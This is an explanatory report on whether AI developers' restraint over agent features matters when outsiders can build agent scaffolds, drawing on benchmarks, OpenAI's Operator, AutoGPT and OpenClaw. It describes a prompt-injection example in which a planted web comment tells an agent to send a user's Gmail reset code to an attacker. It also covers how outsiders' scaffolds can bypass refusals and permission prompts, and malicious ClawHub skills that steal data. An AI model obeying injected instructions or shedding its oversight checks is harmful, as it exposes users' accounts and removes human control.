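# Does It Matter Whether AI Developers Hold Back Agent Features That Outsiders Can Add?

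## What does withholding an agent feature mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and runs in a loop, so it can take actions as well as write answers. For example, it can reserve a table on a restaurant booking site instead of only listing restaurants with free tables. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both sold their own agents since early 2025. Both also sell access to the underlying models through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. Thousands of customers have used these APIs to build agents.

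A developer (the company that trains the model) may decide that an agent is too risky to sell, or may sell one that does less than the model could. Outsiders with API access can then build the missing agent by wrapping their own code around the same model. Some people conclude that the developer's restraint achieves nothing, or makes things worse. Others think the developer's own release matters far more than anything outsiders build. Who is right depends partly on which component of the agent the developer withholds.

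### One loop, with a table to book

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. The harness is often called a scaffold, and definitions of it vary. Anthropic means the instructions and guardrails that the model works under. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself. The wider definition suits this report's question better because outsiders can write all of that code. The harness also includes permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking. For anything else, the harness shows the user a permission prompt, which is a request for approval. Many agents also have an auto-approve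 setting that turns these prompts off.

OpenAI launched a browser agent called Operator in January 2025. In its first demonstration, according to the newsletter thezvi, Operator booked a table for two through the reservation site OpenTable. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind Operator as repeating a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. For a booking, the cycle goes roughly as follows.

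The user types a request for a table for two on Friday at around seven. The scaffold sends the model this request along with standing instructions, a list of possible actions (click at a point, scroll, type) and a screenshot of a browser window. The model reasons in writing about what is on the screen and ends with an action, such as "click on the search box". The model has only produced text, so the scaffold has to carry out the action. It reads the text, moves a virtual mouse, clicks, takes a new screenshot, adds it to the record and calls the model again. In the next round the model types the restaurant's name. A few rounds later the screenshot shows that seven o'clock is taken but half past six and a quarter past eight are free, so the agent has to pick one or ask the user. When the agent reaches the button that confirms the booking, either the model or the scaffold can stop for the user's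 approval. Once the confirmation page appears, the model reports that it has finished and the scaffold stops calling it.

Each screenshot also exposes the agent to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI describes an example on its help page for *ChatGPT agent* (which absorbed Operator in July 2025 and has since been withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work). A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it look through their calendar and email. On a website, the agent reads a comment planted by an attacker, telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. A chatbot without access to the inbox would write something odd if it fell for the same comment, but it could not fetch the code.

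OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), its launch safety document, gives an idea of how much each part of an agent helps stop prompt injection. OpenAI collected 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. With no defences, 62% of them succeeded. Adding written warnings to the model's instructions, which anyone building a scaffold could do, reduced that to 47%. Against the final model, 23% succeeded. OpenAI also ran a separate model that monitored the screen and paused the agent when something looked suspicious. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from OpenAI's own adversarial testing.

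### Where a developer can hold back

A developer can withhold agent features as early as training, by not teaching the model to operate a computer. OpenAI taught its Computer-Using Agent model by example to read a screen and click accurately, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach it to plan, correct its errors and cope with surprises. In January 2025 the model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which the previous best system had managed 22% and people 72.4%. A model without such training can still act, because general training already teaches it a good deal about operating computers, at least through text. In one of OpenAI's tests, creating a Bitcoin wallet, the plain GPT-4o model from which OpenAI built Operator succeeded 86% of the time, while Operator, which kept misreading long strings of characters in its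 screenshots, succeeded 10% of the time. Neither could finish the larger task that included this step.

A developer can also train a model to act and then keep it away from outsiders. OpenAI did this too, briefly. It launched Operator on 23 January 2025 and opened the model to selected API customers on 11 March, nearly seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) had already announced that the model would reach the API soon, so OpenAI only delayed access. A milder restraint is to sell the model without the convenient formats for calling tools. That probably slows outsiders down more than it stops them, since they can ask any capable text model to write its next action in a fixed form and have the scaffold carry it out.

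That leaves the product, which a developer can decline to sell or can sell with limits. Operator, for example, began as a research preview, an early release meant for learning before a wider launch, and was available only to American subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan. Its model could send email, and when OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, one of its 13 mistakes was an email to the wrong person. The product, however, asked the user before sending a message it had drafted. On email sites, it also paused if the user stopped paying attention, which OpenAI called watch mode. It refused to make bank transfers or buy shares, although buying shares on a web page takes much the same clicks and keystrokes as ordering groceries, which it would do. It also blocked certain sites, including many gambling sites and gun retailers.

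These limits were product decisions in the commercial sense, but technically OpenAI implemented them in several places. It had trained the model to ask for confirmation and to decline banking tasks. Watch mode, the blocklist and the monitor were part of the software around the model. Other limits were written instructions. The programmer Simon Willison published the text that OpenAI placed in front of the model. In it, OpenAI tells the model to leave CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that screen out robots, to the user and to refuse tasks involving gambling or song lyrics.

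Whether a limit still applies when an outsider uses the model depends on where the developer put it. Habits trained into the model remain, but written instructions may not, because the outsider can write new ones. When OpenAI opened the API, it warned that this freedom made it easier to get around the model's refusals. The company carried over its checks for prompt injections and sensitive sites as early warnings, and supplied a ready-made sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. It also recommended that outsiders isolate their agents and review the agents' actions, though following this advice was largely up to them.

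### Autonomy as a choice

The Operator example reflects a more general claim made in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Autonomy here means the extent to which the agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, while capability is what it has the means to do. For example, an agent with only a calculator could run for weeks unsupervised, and one with full use of a computer could check in before every click.

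"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels, each named after the user's role. Its example is a research report on the economics of AI, but the levels also apply to booking a restaurant. An operator (unrelated to OpenAI's product of that name) runs the search and gets suggestions from the agent on request. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant leaves the planning and clicking to the agent, but answers its questions about cuisine or price. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as confirming the booking. An observer can read the log and stop the agent, but otherwise learns which restaurant it booked only when it has finished. The model, the tools and the request can be the same at all five levels.

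Feng and colleagues class Operator at the collaborator level. OpenAI later made the agent more capable without giving it more autonomy, which fits their claim. It replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model, but OpenAI's safety document for the new version lists the same confirmations, watch mode and refusal of the highest-risk tasks.

Autonomy is not fully separate from capability. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and it limits which levels are worth offering. For example, it makes little sense to leave bookings to an agent that gets half of them wrong. Users also influence autonomy, because they can move far from the default the designer chose. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and its data on Claude Code, Anthropic's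 programming agent, support this. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and the figure rose to above 40% by 750 sessions.

Still, if autonomy is largely a design choice, whoever designs the agent makes that choice, and this may not be the company that trained the model. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent's autonomy by reading the code that runs it, without starting the agent. For a third-party agent, one built on somebody else's model, the outsider writes that code. A developer that keeps autonomy low in its first-party agent, the one it sells itself, is therefore making a decision only about that product.

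### The two views

On one view, holding back mostly changes who builds the agent. The model is on sale, a scaffold is easy to write and people want agents, so somebody will supply one. That supplier will be a firm or hobbyist with less money for testing and no power to retrain the model. A developer can also do things for its own agent that outsiders cannot easily copy. During one round of testing, OpenAI raised the share of injection attempts that Operator's monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. Anthropic can follow a whole session of Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to reconstruct what an outsider's agent is doing from separate API requests. If the careful company stays out, users get agents that nobody is watching closely. The same reasoning is common in arguments about pausing AI development. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown which let the least cautious catch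 up "could leave everyone less safe". That warning is about whole models, and it does not automatically apply to agent features, because an outsider who adds a scaffold has not caught up technologically.

The opposing view is that a developer's release has effects that an outsider's does not. An open-source agent may reach enthusiasts who are willing to edit configuration files, whereas a button in ChatGPT reaches people who had never thought of letting software handle their inbox. The developer's release also leads banks, employers and rival companies to see this as normal. Feng and colleagues say that releases such as Operator accelerated the entry of agents into society. Competitors respond to such releases, and OpenAI conceded in 2023 that deployments might end up "accelerating an unsafe race". A release may also improve the outsiders' agents. OpenAI trained a model to use a computer,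 put it into Operator and then sold it to anyone building a rival, so people who say outsiders would have built a feature anyway are sometimes pointing to abilities that outsiders got from the developer.

Developers have another argument for release, iterative deployment, which would hold even if there were no outsiders. It means releasing systems early and in steps, so that problems appear while the stakes are low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this approach with the company's earlier caution over GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to release. OpenAI reasons that if powerful AI arrives in one jump, caution out of proportion to today's systems is good practice, but that if it arrives gradually, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one, and society needs the time to adjust. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive,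 Sam Altman (2026), calls the GPT-2 worry misplaced and the resulting strategy one of the most important things the company has worked out.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, publicly disagreed and accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought its account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The principle of iterative deployment also does not fully support the conclusion that people draw from it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks, then in limited use inside the company, failed in ways its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the episode also shows that a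 developer can learn from use in steps without selling anything, though a few hundred colleagues will presumably not run into everything that the public would.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how much outsiders can add. If a few hundred lines of scaffold can turn any good model into a working agent, a developer that merely declines to sell one has withheld very little. If the agent works only after special training, the developer controls the essential part. AutoGPT, a scaffold that an outsider published in 2023, was an early test of how much outsiders could add. The answer may well differ between features, since deleting a permission prompt is much easier than teaching a model to read a screen.

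The first view depends on outsiders' agents being considerably riskier than what the developer would have sold. People usually argue about OpenClaw, an agent that an outsider released and that spread widely, but one notorious agent is weak evidence about typical ones. A company building a booking assistant for its own customers, for example, has its own reasons to be careful.

Even if third-party agents are much riskier, a first-party agent reduces risk only to the extent that it draws people away from them. The displacement share is the fraction of the first-party agent's users who would otherwise have used a third-party agent. For these users, the release replaces a larger risk with a smaller one. The rest would have done the task by hand, so the release exposes them to a new risk, however convenient the agent is. A safer agent with ten times as many users can easily do more total harm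 than the riskier one it was meant to replace.

The indirect effects of a release are the hardest to measure. Rivals may hurry, outsiders may copy the developer's defaults or remove them, and the public may get used to agents gradually or all at once. Some of these effects favour releasing. If a developer ships an agent that asks for confirmation before it sends anything, the rest of the industry may adopt the same default. But the release may also lead competitors to ship sooner than they had planned, with defaults of their own choosing.

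## How much can outsiders add to a model?

Besides running the basic loop, an outsider's scaffold can give the model extra tools, keep notes for it, retry failed requests, split a long task into short ones and keep calling the model overnight without supervision. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes several scaffolds of this kind. For example, OpenClaw connects a model to messaging apps, and Hermes carries a memory and a library of skills from one session to the next.

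Even with a scaffold, the model still has to choose the next action, detect whether the last step worked, and keep to what the user asked for. Developers train models to do this, but an outsider who can only send requests through an API can do little to teach these skills.

### AutoGPT

In spring 2023, AutoGPT led many people to think that a good scaffold might be enough. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, wrote AutoGPT to turn GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into an agent that pursued a goal by itself.

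thezvi, in *On AutoGPT*, described the design at the time. The user typed in a goal, such as researching the market for a product. AutoGPT asked GPT-4 to write a list of tasks that would lead to the goal and to put them in order. It then had GPT-4 carry out the task at the top of the list, with plug-ins for browsing the web and reaching other services, and saved the result in a memory outside the model. In the next round GPT-4 could look at what AutoGPT had saved, correct itself, add new tasks and reorder the list.

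AutoGPT spread very fast. By April it was number one on GitHub, where programmers share code, and people were already building extras for it, including a connection to a bitcoin wallet. A venture capitalist made a similar program by having GPT-4 write the code. Somebody set up ChaosGPT, an agent told to destroy the human race.

None of these agents got much done. thezvi wrote that AutoGPT had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then softened this slightly because some users had found it useful for market research. It got distracted, went round in loops and left tasks half-finished. Most of the good reports were about tasks GPT-4 could already do, where AutoGPT saved the user some prompting.

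An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). GPT-4 could write a decent plan and carry out many of the steps, but an agent also has to be reliable, or at least good at noticing when something has gone wrong, and AutoGPT depended on GPT-4 for that too.

AutoGPT's failure did not settle whether the model or the scaffold was to blame, since both were crude. thezvi pointed out that the interfaces were terrible and many basic tools did not exist yet. He thought the loops would be easy to fix, and expected the whole internet to achieve a great deal through years of tinkering. He also predicted that people would soon learn from this tinkering which problems lay in the model and which only needed a better scaffold.

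### Learning to use a screen

The difficulty of reading a screen turned out to be a limitation of the model. To click a button, a model that works from screenshots has to give the scaffold the button's position in pixels. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, models have difficulty with this for much the same reason that they struggle to count the letters in a word, and training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers had expected, and the model began to retry when it ran into obstacles.

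Most tasks in OSWorld, the test of everyday computer use, take a person a couple of minutes. The first Claude trained for computer control, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone. The next best model scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70-75%. The model behind Operator reached 38.1% in January 2025.

Outsiders could have added some of the improvement in this period. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that Claude's score rose from 14.9% to 22.0% when Anthropic let it take more steps. In OpenAI's tests, its model found a concert hall that met a customer's requirements in 8 out of 10 attempts when the instructions spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in 3 out of 10 when they did not. But with an unfamiliar text editor, the model succeeded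 in only 4 out of 10 attempts even with detailed instructions. OpenAI explained that the model had not seen many such interfaces in training.

Since then, models have overtaken people on the original kind of task. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The best system of any kind, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%, so there was little room left for anyone's extra machinery to improve scores.

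*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim using a tutorial, a bank account, receipts and an email that arrives halfway through. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Steel.dev's rankings show Claude Fable 5.1 fully completing 41.7% later that year, though Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and grading for that run.

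The scores are much higher and closer together with partial credit. Steel.dev lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.0% for Sai, an agent from the smaller company Simular. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sai fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks. The runs used different settings, so small differences mean little, but an outsider's agent was clearly competitive.

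*OSWorld 2.0* also examined why agents failed. They forgot constraints that the user had stated, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. Poor clicking was rarely the cause. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from or repairing its own mistakes. By 2026, then, reading a screen was no longer the main obstacle, and the remaining weaknesses looked a lot like AutoGPT's, although on far harder tasks.

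### One model in several scaffolds

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold contributes is to change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. Test designers now often record the model and scaffold separately. For example, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 twice for the command-line test Terminal-Bench, once in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, and once in a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2.

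METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses its own general-purpose scaffolds, and people suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better because so much work had gone into them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. ReAct is about as simple as a scaffold can be, since the agent just acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

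The developers' products did no better. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

There are reasons for caution about this result. Anthropic and OpenAI designed these products for a user who checks in from time to time, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also thought that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better there, and that its own adaptations of both products were somewhat rough. Even so, METR had seen the same pattern with earlier models. ReAct is simpler than AutoGPT, with no task list or ranking of priorities, yet with Claude Opus 4.5 it kept up with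 a product that Anthropic had optimised for Claude models. This suggests that AutoGPT's main problem was the model it ran on, GPT-4.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison in November. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, based on real requests to AI assistants, in five scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and a minimal one called Pi. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in total. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the scaffolds' ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%.

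Koc and colleagues divided the variation in average scores, measured as squared distances from the overall average, among possible causes. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% and the choice of scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from chance and from particular pairings working unusually well or badly. The model's share was so high partly because the study included some weak models. Among the five best models, it was 65.6%, and the scaffold's share was 16.5%. All five scaffolds were mature products, so the study shows that good scaffolds are close to interchangeable, but not that a model can do without one. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and OpenClaw came first, but only by a hundredth of a percentage point.

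One task was to choose a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records. The agent chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Most of the failures occurred because the user had also asked which files settled the decision, and the agent didn't name them all. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. On this task, the scaffold strongly affected how well the agent reported its work but had little effect on whether it chose the right restaurant.

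Models with lower average scores generally depended more on the scaffold in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. Each model ran once per task in each scaffold. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, scored 65.1 in the OpenCode scaffold and 25.9 in Goose. These scores include partial credit. The share of tasks done perfectly was more sensitive to the scaffold, differing by about nine points between scaffolds even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model.

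A scaffold can also make a model perform much worse if the two are poorly matched. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote a small plugin with a screenshot tool and nine basic actions, such as clicking and typing, and added it to several existing agents that worked mainly through text commands. They tested the agents on 114 tasks that required both looking at the screen and running commands. The table compares their June results with Koc and colleagues' November results.

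| Model | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex (OpenAI) | OpenClaw (outsider) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% | 35.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 33.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | Koc and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.7% | 62.4% | Koc and colleagues |

In June each model did best in its own developer's scaffold, nearly as well in the outsider's, and very badly in the rival's. Li and colleagues suspect that a model picks up habits that fit particular tool formats and styles of instruction. In November the home advantage was smaller and unreliable. Claude Fable 5.2 got its best score, 65.3%, in Hermes, and GPT-6 Astra got the same score in Pi. The two studies used different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the newer models are more adaptable.

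*WeaveBench* also illustrates how tools and training depend on each other. Li and colleagues retested some models without the plugin, using only commands. None passed more than 3.5% of the tasks, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks that needed a screen. But the plugin did little for a model that could not use it. With the same plugin in OpenClaw, GPT-5.1-codex passed 1.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 33.3%.

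### Making up for a weak model

The scaffolds discussed so far are general-purpose. A scaffold that targets a specific weakness can add much more. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents better at staying on task without changing the model. They work at Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, but they added the same scaffold to Anthropic's Claude, so an outsider could have done this too.

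Their scaffold divides the work between three roles, usually played by the same model. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires and what is finished, and assigns the next small job. An executor does the job, starting with a fresh memory to avoid clutter from old mistakes. An auditor then inspects the computer to see what the executor did, without permission to change anything. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

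In one example, an agent running Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code recognised that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps, a kind of failure that would have been familiar to AutoGPT's users. With the added layer, the manager recorded that the interaction had failed and what evidence was still missing, and later executors went straight to collecting that evidence.

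The layer raised Qwen's pass rate on the *WeaveBench* tasks from 51.8% to 80.7%. On the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, it raised complete successes from 2.8% to 8.3%, and on 34 of those tasks it raised the number Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed from seven to twelve. These are large gains for code that anyone can download. They make sense because errors build up over a long task. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps gets through a 300-step task about 5% of the time, and catching half of those mistakes raises this to about 22%.

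The checking can be expensive, especially with a weaker model. Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that API customers pay for) on the *WeaveBench* tasks, and 3.6 times as much output on *OSWorld 2.0*. But Claude Opus 4.7 used about a third fewer tokens on a set of 17 game-related tasks, presumably because it needed less rework. The gains were also smaller where success depended on a single hard step, such as a piece of mathematics. Ma and colleagues write that auditing "cannot supply a capability that the model does not possess". The 8.3% score is still well below the 18.2% that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved on the same test without this help.

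Memory seems to help more modestly. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which gave agents two trials, all six models that ran in both Hermes and OpenClaw completed more tasks in Hermes. The average difference was 2.36 percentage points in the first trial and 5.56 in the second. The increase is consistent with Hermes making better use of experience, but Hermes also used 1.9 times as many tokens in the second trial, and in four of the twelve comparisons it completed only one more task than OpenClaw.

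### Which restraints outsiders can undo

A developer that sells a capable model but not an agent is withholding something outsiders can easily replace. METR's plain loop did as well as Claude Code, and several outsiders' scaffolds did as well as the developers' own. Outsiders can also write code that lets a model run unattended for longer, gives it memory and more tools, or removes a permission prompt. Anthropic seems to have expected outsiders to build on its model when it first released computer control in October 2024. It offered the ability through its API, and companies such as Replit and DoorDash were already trying out uses for it. Outsiders cannot copy the developer's reach, but that is a separate matter from the agent's ability.

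Scaffolding can't give outsiders access to a model that its developer withholds, but they can use a competitor's model instead. During the roughly seven weeks when OpenAI kept Operator's model out of its API, Anthropic was already selling computer control to anyone who wanted to build with it. Claude was considerably worse on OSWorld at the time, so the delay did limit the quality of what outsiders could build. Withholding a model therefore limits outsiders only to the extent that the best alternative on sale is worse.

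Outsiders have the most trouble adding an ability that the developer has not trained at all. AutoGPT did not make GPT-4 reliable, despite the enthusiasm around it, and a screenshot tool barely helped GPT-5.1-codex. A clever scaffold can partly compensate when a model forgets things or fails to check its work, though with some drawbacks, but only if the model can already do most of the individual steps.

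This kind of restraint is also the hardest for a developer to practise. Claude learned to use a computer from a few simple programs, so an ability may well spread from training meant for something else. Outsiders can also sometimes work around a missing ability. Li and colleagues found that, on the original OSWorld, an agent that used only text commands and could not see the screen took half as many steps as one that could, with about the same accuracy. To prevent this, a developer would have to make its model worse at writing commands, a skill customers pay for. The same goes for staying on task and recovering from errors, which are useful in almost everything a model does.

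Developers achieve less by holding back access or training when capable open-weight models are available. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters and train them further, and no developer can withdraw them. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists one such model, Kimi K2.6, at 73.1% in May 2026, just behind GPT-5.4 at 75%. But Kimi finished only 4.6% of the much longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, while Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6%, so for demanding work outsiders still depended heavily on what the leading developers chose to sell.

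## What happened when an outsider released OpenClaw?

OpenClaw, one of the outsiders' scaffolds in the tests above, began as a hobby. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had sold his PDF software company, wanted an AI assistant that would do chores on his computer. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was annoyed that no such thing existed, so he made a prototype in an hour. Willison dates the first entry in the project's code history to 25 November 2025.

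Steinberger first called the agent Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week. The code is free for anyone to use and change. None of the big developers was selling anything quite like it, so its first year is the best evidence so far about what happens when an outsider releases such an agent before they do.

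### What OpenClaw could do that other agents could not

OpenClaw runs in the background on the user's own computer, and the user sends it messages through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. For example, the user might ask it to book a restaurant table for two on Friday. The scaffold passes this message to a model along with plain text files stored on the computer. One file describes the agent's personality, another lists the user's preferences, and a third contains the agent's notes from earlier sessions. The model can then check the user's calendar, open the user's browser and book the table.

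Up to the booking, OpenClaw's loop is much the same as Operator's. The bigger difference comes afterwards, because OpenClaw's scaffold runs the model at regular intervals even if the user has sent nothing. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* calls this a heartbeat cycle. If the restaurant emails on Thursday to say that its kitchen has flooded, the agent can read the email, book somewhere else and text the user, possibly before the user has seen the email.

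AI developers' own agents at the time were more confined than OpenClaw. Operator worked only in a browser on OpenAI's servers. Claude Code could run commands on the user's computer, but Anthropic made it for programmers. Both regularly stopped for the user's approval. Kaoutar El Maghraoui of IBM contrasted OpenClaw with agents whose provider tightly controls the model, memory, tools and security. She called OpenClaw a "loose, open-source layer" that could be very powerful if given full access to the system.

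Most of OpenClaw's individual abilities were already on sale in other products. Steinberger combined them, gave the agent a way to start work by itself, and left most decisions about limits to the user. Much of what else the agent could do came from the model. Roytburg reports that Steinberger was struck by the agent solving problems he had not programmed it to solve, such as transcribing voice messages.

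### How much came from the developers

OpenClaw depended on first-party agents in two ways. The first was in writing the code. Steinberger told AFP that he built it while playing around with AI coding tools. In an October 2025 post that Willison quotes, Steinberger said he had moved completely to the command-line version of Codex and was running three to eight copies at once. The first entry in the code history came six weeks later, so Codex probably wrote much of the early code, although he may have used other tools as well.

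OpenClaw also depended on Anthropic for its model and for the means of running it. According to 凤凰网's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the great majority of users ran OpenClaw on Claude, and Steinberger later said he had tuned it heavily for Anthropic's models. An earlier commentary on the same site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), explains that tools like OpenClaw automated Claude through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, or through a mode of Claude Code that takes one instruction, carries it out and exits. When it used Claude Code, OpenClaw was partly a way of sending text messages to that program. This describes the tools in 2026, and the first prototype may have worked differently.

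If OpenAI and Anthropic had never released coding agents, Steinberger could still have written OpenClaw, because he was an experienced engineer and the basic loop is short. But it would have taken him more than an hour, and he might not have bothered, since by Roytburg's count this was his 44th AI-related project. This complicates the claim that outsiders will build whatever developers hold back. A developer might reasonably think a supervised coding agent is safe enough to sell and an unsupervised personal assistant is not. But once the coding agent is on sale, customers can use it to build the assistant in an afternoon.

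### How far it spread

OpenClaw became popular about two months after Steinberger started it. United Nations University reports that it gained 60,000 stars in 72 hours on GitHub, where programmers star projects to bookmark or praise them. Roytburg gives a total of 145,000 stars by early February 2026, and Willison gives 196,000 on 15 February, by which time 600 people had contributed code. In July, the foundation that now looks after the project wrote on the OpenClaw blog that people were creating 4.5 million new agents, which it calls "claws", every week.

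Stars take no effort to give, and the weekly figure is hard to interpret. If it counts downloads, it includes the same people many times, because every update is another download. OpenClaw's programmers released 106 stable versions in 230 days, or about one every two days. Other data suggest that interest was already falling. 凤凰网 reports that weekly downloads from npm, a popular site for distributing software packages, peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March and had returned to their pre-craze level by the end of August. Yet ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), an automated summary of a talk Steinberger gave that month, mentions 4.7 million downloads in a single week, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing.

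The decline in new attention is clearer. According to 凤凰网, OpenClaw gained about 5,900 stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week in late August. Visits to its page halved in April, from a peak of 28.8 million to 14.2 million, and later fell below 10 million. In February, Chinese programmers were earning money by installing OpenClaw in people's homes, and by April they were offering home visits to uninstall it.

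### Exposed installations and malicious add-ons

Many users accidentally put their agents on the open internet, where strangers could reach the control page. Censys, which scans the internet, counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, which works like a password, so a stranger who found the page could not necessarily use the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another security company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 and considered 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable. According to the blog longform.social, the count peaked at 135,000 in February, and Censys found 63,070 at the end of March. The size of that fall is uncertain because different companies count differently. The blog also notes that taking an agent off the public internet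 does not reduce its access to the user's files and accounts.

Sources disagree about whether Steinberger or the users were responsible. Techzine, drawing on SecurityScorecard, writes that OpenClaw accepted connections from anywhere by default. Censys writes that by default OpenClaw accepted connections only from the user's own computer, and that the instructions recommended a protected connection for remote use. In his spring 2026 talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger also described the recommended setup as local or on a private network. Who was responsible may depend on the version or on how people installed OpenClaw.

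According to Techzine, most OpenClaw installations were running older versions, even though a release on 29 January had fixed the known vulnerabilities. OpenAI could fix Operator for everyone at once because it ran on OpenAI's servers, but Steinberger had to rely on thousands of users to install his fixes. Many of them had presumably set up the agent by following a video and then forgotten about it.

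Add-ons were the other big problem. OpenClaw users can extend their agents with "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. SC Media reports that in an early audit, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then available and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. All but six of those seemed to belong to a single campaign. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a count from a few days later and traces the 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The attackers presented the skills as cryptocurrency bots and productivity tools, but the skills stole data and opened backdoors into users' computers. ClawHub let anyone publish a skill if their GitHub account was more than a week old.

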